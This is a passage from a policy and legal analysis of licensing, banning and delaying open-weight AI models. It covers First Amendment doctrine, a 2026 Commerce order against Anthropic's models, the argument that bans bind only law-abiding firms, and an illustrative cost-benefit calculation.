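Salib and his co-authors would answer that the authority objects to what the model enables people to do, and that courts have repeatedly upheld such limits even on source code. They think courts should apply intermediate scrutiny and that a careful safety law would survive it. They even defend a safety test that no developer could pass with current methods, comparing it to a dry state's ban on all open fires, which is allowed even if protesters then cannot burn effigies. This matters for open weights because anyone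 can remove a published model's safeguards, so a sufficiently capable model might never pass. Their argument fails only for extreme rules, such as refusing every application unread or setting a standard high in order to block all releases.

Mark thinks an approval law could survive strict scrutiny too. He relies on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government bar an American group from training designated terrorist organisations in peaceful dispute resolution. The government did not have to show that an attack was imminent. Mark infers that courts would accept a future risk, and would do so more readily for biological weapons than for people losing control of an AI system.

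*Holder* probably helps the government less than Mark suggests. The Court stressed that the law covered only support given in coordination with a terrorist group or under its direction, and left people free to speak independently. A developer who puts weights on a public hub is not coordinating with anyone. The case still supports the view that judges defer to the government on national security. Mark advises lawmakers to assume strong free-speech protection and draft accordingly.

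### Building the safeguards in anyway

Vagle (2026) similarly argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections, even though he considers it unclear whether weights are speech. This is sensible because a law with these protections has a chance of surviving if courts later decide that weights are speech, and applicants will have had a fair procedure even if courts decide otherwise.

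The June order to Anthropic had almost none of these protections. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that the company may have had as little as ninety minutes to comply, and that Commerce published no criteria. The terms for lifting the order came out of private negotiations. The export control statute also exempts Commerce's decisions from the law people normally use to challenge federal agencies in court. The judges in *Bernstein* objected to a similar combination of wide discretion and no court review.

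The proposals in Congress do better, since the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would expire and the Senate draft would reportedly allow a challenge in federal court. But a company that has to bring the challenge may also have to prove its case, whereas *Freedman* would require the government to go to court and prove its own.

The deadline would be the hardest part to get right. If the authority misses it and silence counts as approval, a testing backlog could let an untested model go online permanently. If silence counts as refusal, the authority can block a release by doing nothing, which the *Freedman* rule is meant to prevent. A law could let the authority ask a judge for a short extension by presenting evidence about the particular model.

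A short deadline for licensing decisions is realistic only if few models need approval. A rule limited to training runs above 10^26 operations might produce a handful of applications a year. If the rule also covered derivative models, the regulator could not meet the deadline, because developers upload far too many of them to model hubs.

### No ruling on weights yet

As of December 2026, no American court appears to have decided whether model weights are speech. The closest opportunity was the lawsuit over the Anthropic order. Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company, filed it in Washington on June 23. The company claimed that losing Fable threatened its existence (Business Standard, *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*). Its complaint argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the export control and emergency statutes (MLex, *Anthropic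 customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5*, 2026).

No ruling in the case is known. Commerce lifted the order a week after Legion sued, and courts usually dismiss a case once nothing is left to decide. They make an exception if the government is likely to take the same action against the same plaintiff again and end it before a court can rule. Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, worried that officials could treat another company, such as OpenAI, the same way, but that would not necessarily meet the exception.

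A victory for Legion might not have settled much about weights, because the company wanted access to a closed service and judges generally avoid constitutional questions when they can decide a case under a statute. The Harvard Law Review essay on the order notes that the published-information exclusion and the informational-materials exemption both build free-speech values into ordinary law. A publisher of open weights could win under either without a court deciding whether weights are speech.

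Anthropic won a First Amendment case in August 2026 after the Defense Department labelled it a supply-chain risk. The company had publicly refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against it for its criticism, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*. She did not consider whether AI models are speech. The ruling would still help a laboratory that believed an authority had refused it a licence to punish it for criticism, since such retaliation is unlawful even when the government may regulate the product.

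The policy writer Dean Ball, quoted in thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, asked which facts would best persuade a court that creating, distributing and using frontier AI is protected expression. The code cases suggest that the best plaintiff would be a university researcher. Bernstein and Junger were academics who wanted to share their work with colleagues and students, and a scientist whose published weights let others check an experiment would resemble them more than a company releasing a commercial product would.

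### Developers, hubs and possession

A licensing rule for developers raises the prior-restraint question directly. Lawmakers could avoid it by punishing harmful releases afterwards, which the First Amendment allows more easily. But a penalty after publication leaves copies of the weights in circulation, so the method that is safest in court does the least to keep a dangerous model off people's computers. A duty to publish a safety report, as in the FRONTIER Act, is not a prior restraint in the same way, but companies could challenge it as compelled speech. In 2024 an appeals court blocked, on those grounds, the part of a California law that required social-media companies to report how they moderate certain kinds of content.

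The law on booksellers is relevant to rules for hubs that host models. In 1959 the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Los Angeles bookseller for stocking an obscene book, because the law did not require proof that he knew what was in it. Such a law would lead booksellers to stock only what they had read. If weights count as speech, Congress could not punish Hugging Face for hosting a model it had no reason to know was unapproved, but could probably require the hub to check a public register or act on a notice.

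Officials who informally pressure a hub may also break the law. The Supreme Court confirmed in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that the government may not coerce a private company into suppressing someone else's speech. An uploader could use that ruling if Nvidia removed a model because of a threat from federal officials, but would have to prove that the officials made a threat rather than a request.

The Supreme Court's January 2025 decision upholding the TikTok statute would encourage anyone drafting a similar law for model hubs, but Congress would need a different justification, such as the models' dangerous capabilities. The Court assumed that the First Amendment applied, used intermediate scrutiny, and relied on the government's interest in keeping the data of 170 million American users away from China. That interest would not apply to a copy of K3 on an American server, which sends no data to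 Moonshot.

A ban on possession involves no licence to speak, so the *Freedman* safeguards have little bearing on it. Its opponents would cite *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), in which the Supreme Court protected a man who kept obscene films at home. The October 2026 ruling in *Anderegg* gave similar protection to some AI-generated images. Neither case covers weights if weights are not speech. An owner could still argue that the ban stops them from using the model to write or find information, a users' right that Rozenshtein recognises. That claim would be weak against a ban on one model with close substitutes. It would be much stronger against a ban on every capable model that people can run privately, because lawyers and journalists may have good reason not to send confidential material to an online service.

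## Would only law-abiding firms be bound?

A licensing rule that survives in court could still fail in practice. Critics argue that published weights spread around the world at once and that anyone planning a crime will ignore a ban, so licensing restricts only the companies and researchers who obey it. They have made this argument against several rules since 2023, and it is much stronger against some than others.

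### The argument from 2023 to 2026

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, made an early version of this argument in June 2023. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they wrote that "malicious actors can simply ignore the licensing requirements", meaning people who would train a model without a licence, not people who would download one. Training Falcon, one of the best open models at the time, had taken 60 days on 384 chips. That is about 553,000 chip-hours, or roughly $800,000 at the lowest cloud price they found. They expected costs to keep falling, so licensing would at most "buy a few years of time" before too many people could afford to build a given model.

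A month later, Jeremy Howard (2023) replied to the licensing proposal by Anderljung and colleagues in an essay, *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, called models "just a bunch of numbers" that people can copy and pass to friends for free. He predicted that licensing would divide the world into those with full models and those limited to restricted services. The first group would include large companies, governments, organised crime and "everyone that accesses darknet sites where hackers distribute those weights", so a thief would have a better model than an honest person without a licence.

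The release of Kimi K3 revived the argument. The reporter Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, wrote that published weights are "shared globally in minutes" and that a US ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers. Stout argues that export controls can at best delay the spread of even bulky physical equipment, and that weights are far harder to control because copying them costs almost nothing.

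Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, partly agrees, although he wants mandatory safety tests. In a July 2026 statement for Anthropic, he wrote that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would not reduce the risk of cyberattacks or biological attacks, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". Such a ban would protect American AI companies, including his own, from competition.

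Peng and Amodei object to banning models that are already public, and the takedowns of LLaMA and Stable Diffusion support their objection. Howard, Kapoor and Narayanan object to requiring licences to build models. A model on a laboratory's own servers has not spread, so they have to show that others would train the same model or steal it.

### What honest users would lose

People who obey a ban would give up something valuable. The July letter with 179 signatories, which the Atlantic Council quotes, cites a survey of founders in the network of the startup investor Y Combinator. Nearly half of respondents used open-weight models in their products. The signatories call a ban "a tax on intelligence" that foreign competitors would not pay.

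Firms with little money would lose the most. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) advises Britain not to copy any American ban, because doing so would most hurt British firms that cannot afford the largest American laboratories' fees. It cites an estimate by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that about 80% of startups using open models depend on Chinese ones. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has said that one in four tokens generated comes from an open model, according to Tom's Hardware (2026).

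Most of these numbers come from people with a stake in the outcome. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and investors want their startups to have cheap suppliers. The figures also measure how much firms use open models, not how much they would lose without them. A startup that could switch to an approved model for a slightly higher price would lose much less than the full value of its AI.

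Defenders against cyberattacks are honest users too. According to Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Hugging Face used GLM 5.2 to analyse the July break-in and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which it said would usually take days. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the industry letter of July 24, accepts that modified versions of open models are hard to trace, but argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'.

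Amodei doubts that wide access always favours defenders. He worries that a capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. The Hugging Face case supports the letter's position on computer security but has no bearing on biology.

Rules that apply only to the release of weights would also not cover closed developers. *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), a later essay by Howard, points out that a company selling access to its model without publishing the weights would lose nothing under such a rule and might gain from its competitors' difficulties. This criticism doesn't apply to the Risk Evaluation Act or the FRONTIER Act, which also cover models offered as a service.

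### Would restriction move use out of sight?

A ban could also change where people use a model. Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative would push people towards informal channels, foreign cloud companies and providers outside Western rules. Authorities would then see less of what people do with AI, and the risk might not fall in proportion.

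His evidence comes from other restrictions. The US Justice Department broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. In a 2025 Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using public AI tools their organisations had prohibited.

Both findings show that people evade restrictions, but neither shows that the restrictions failed to reduce use. Nobody knows how many chips China would have bought without the controls. The survey counts organisations with any suspected rule-breaking, not the share of employees involved, and breaking an employer's policy is much less risky than breaking the law. Those employees were mostly using hosted services, whose operators can see what they type.

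A ban that displaces users reduces supervision only if those users were supervised before. Authorities already cannot see what someone does with a model at home, so a ban would not reduce their oversight there. The displacement argument is stronger for inference hosts, because if a ban drove a fraudster from an American host to a rented server abroad, investigators would lose the host's records.

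Gomes still favours government action on open models. He expects that subsidised access to monitored cloud services would keep more people within reach of auditors, but not those who want to avoid auditing. His preferred solution is to build checks into chips, which would take years to have its full effect because people would keep using the chips they already own.

Displacement can also happen between countries. Nathan Lambert and Kevin Xu argue in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* (Interconnects) that limiting open models in the United States would push the rest of the world towards Chinese ones. The risk is real if the United States acts alone, but an agreement with China on the same limits would remove most of it.

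### Replies to the sceptics

MacCarthy compares the argument that only law-abiding firms would be bound to the slogan that if governments outlaw guns, only outlaws will have guns. Many countries have banned guns anyway, and he believes they are much safer for it. Governments also enforce laws against copyright infringement and child sexual abuse images, although determined offenders break both. He expects a banned model to become like other goods on the dark web, which most people and companies avoid even though they could find them.

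Copyright is a closer comparison than guns, since model weights can be copied for free and guns can't. Britain's 2014 blocks on piracy sites reduced piracy among the affected users even though the blocks were easy to get around. Obstacles like these stop people who are only mildly interested. A teenager who wants to make a fake nude of a classmate may give up after two dead links, but a criminal gang won't.

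If a ban reduces the number of people using a model, and law-abiding users leave at a higher rate than lawbreakers, then lawbreakers will make up a larger share of those who remain. A ban can therefore appear to fail even when it works, because lawbreakers could account for most of the model's remaining users while fewer of them use it than before.

Misusers also depend on law-abiding firms for nearly everything, although the sceptics tend to treat the two as separate groups. Someone who wants to misuse K3 needs a laboratory to train it, a hub to store it and usually a cloud company to run it. MacCarthy makes this point about hubs and clouds, but it applies even more strongly to the laboratory, because if the laboratory obeys a licence refusal, nobody else can download the model.

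Supporters of licensing therefore target the first release, which only a few well-funded organisations can make. Howard replies that thousands of companies could afford $100 million for a training run. That is true, but those companies have addresses, and their managers could go to prison, so a licence can bind them.

He also suggests that gamers could pool their graphics cards. The example model in the section on individuals needed 1.2 × 10^26 operations, so 100,000 cards, each sustaining 10^14 operations per second, would need about 139 days of constant work. This estimate leaves out the harder problems. Home connections are far slower than the links inside a data centre, and no gaming card can hold a model with 200 billion weights. As far as is publicly known, nobody has trained a model of that size this way.

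Training costs are falling, as Kapoor and Narayanan point out, and this would eventually weaken a licence on training. They report that training an image classifier to a fixed standard became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019. At that pace, the cost of a $100 million run would take about eight and a half years to fall to $1 million. Language models may be getting cheaper faster, but this suggests that for years only large organisations could train a given model from scratch. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that licensing only the most powerful models might be "more feasible", but add that governments would need extraordinary powers to enforce it unless every capable developer complied voluntarily.

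Theft is a better objection. Howard expects people to get weights through bribery, blackmail and hacking, and a single leak would be enough. Even the security requirements of a development licence might not stop a foreign intelligence service. But a service that stole a model would have good reason to keep it secret, so not every theft would put the weights online.

### A small model of costs and benefits

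The sceptics and their critics are partly disagreeing about quantities, and a simple calculation shows which ones matter:

net benefit = (number of misusers × share the rule stops × harm each would do) − legitimate use lost

Harm here means harm beyond what the person could do without the model, for example with a search engine or another model. Researchers call this marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues concluded in 2024 that existing research was insufficient to estimate it for open models, so all the numbers below are invented for illustration.

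Suppose a model attracts 10,000 casual misusers a year who each do $2,000 of harm, and 100 determined ones who each do $1 million, for a total of $120 million. Suppose also that honest users would lose $50 million a year if they had to give up the model.

A ban imposed after release might stop 60% of casual misusers, preventing $12 million of harm, and 5% of determined ones, preventing $5 million. The table compares this with three other cases.

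| Rule | Harm prevented | Legitimate use lost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban after release | $17m | $50m | −$33m |
| Ban after release, with a good approved substitute for honest users | $17m | $10m | +$7m |
| Ban after release on a model made for abuse | $17m | $0 | +$17m |
| Refusal before release, stopping 95% of casual and 60% of determined misusers | $79m | $50m | +$29m |

The sceptic is right in the first case. The ban stops almost 60% of misusers but prevents only 14% of the harm, because the people who give up are the least dangerous. To break even, it would have to stop 38% of the determined group as well.

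The second case shows that even a ban that some users evade is worth having if companies can move to an approved model at little cost. Displacement could reverse this result. Suppose hosts had been catching misuse that would have done another $8 million of harm, and the ban drove the people responsible to private servers. The net benefit would fall from $7 million to −$1 million.

Refusing a licence before release works better because most determined misusers cannot train or steal a comparable model. The 60% figure is a guess, and it would be much lower if another laboratory had already published a similar model.

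Including catastrophic risk could change this result. MacCarthy recounts that Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model without guardrails how to make poliovirus in order to start a pandemic, and that it answered. The account does not establish whether the answer would have worked. Suppose a model created a 1% chance each year of an attack costing $100 billion, an expected harm of $1 billion a year. A ban after release that stopped 5% of that risk would prevent another $50 million of expected harm and turn the −$33 million into +$17 million. If the chance were 0.01%, the ban would prevent only another $500,000 of expected harm, and the total would still be negative.

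That calculation depends on the 5%, a share nobody has measured for any model. Someone able to carry out a biological attack is probably patient enough to find a copy of the weights, and if a ban after release stopped none of these people, the size of the catastrophe would not matter to the calculation. The sceptics are most persuasive about models that are already public, useful to many businesses and no more dangerous than their competitors, which describes most open-weight models on Hugging Face.

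A government could improve the result by choosing which models to restrict. *Beyond the Binary* proposes letting a risk assessment decide how openly a developer may release each model. Legitimate users would then lose only the models that do badly. Just Security's proposal to tie market access to safety tests would work the same way. China already makes developers submit models to its internet regulator before offering them to the public, although the regulator checks them mainly for political content.

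### What is a delay of four to seven months worth?

A refusal works only until somebody else publishes an equally good model. In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. Uren reports that in July the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found leading open-weight models four to seven months behind on cybersecurity tasks, depending on the measure. Clark (2026) adds in *Import AI 465* that the institute found the gap had narrowed during the year. K3's weights were not yet public, and Uren considers K3 a significant advance on the open models that AISI tested.

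These figures compare open models with closed ones, so they give only a rough estimate of how long a capability would stay private if the American government refused to let a frontier laboratory publish a model and Chinese laboratories carried on as before. Refusing a model that was no better than existing open ones would achieve nothing. If the Chinese government also refused permission to its laboratories, the delay could be much longer.

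In the illustrative example, refusal before release was worth $29 million a year, or about $10 million over four months and $17 million over seven. A shorter delay reduces the harm prevented and the legitimate use lost in the same proportion, so it cannot turn a good rule into a bad one unless the rule also has fixed costs. If testing and paperwork cost $12 million per model, refusal would produce a net loss over four months but a net gain over seven.

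Its value also depends on what defenders do with the time. In computer security they can do a lot, because fixing a software flaw removes it from every machine that installs the update. Anthropic and OpenAI have given selected security firms early access to their strongest cyber models so the firms can find flaws before attackers do. In July the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most servers, disclosed 442 vulnerabilities in three days. Uren thinks AI tools probably found them, though nobody has confirmed it. Four months is long enough to fix many such flaws, although some organisations install updates late or never.

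A four-month delay would help much less against a biological weapon if Amodei is right that building a defence takes several years. It would still postpone the danger. If the model would otherwise be public for ten years, the delay would cut the time at risk by about 3%.

If the rule applied to every new generation of models, the gain would recur, and misusers would always be working with tools a few months older than they could otherwise have had. Amodei's other proposals, stricter controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation, could widen that gap by slowing the Chinese laboratories that close it. He also wants China to join a global testing system, and thinks it might cooperate on biological weapons because it would be a victim of them too.
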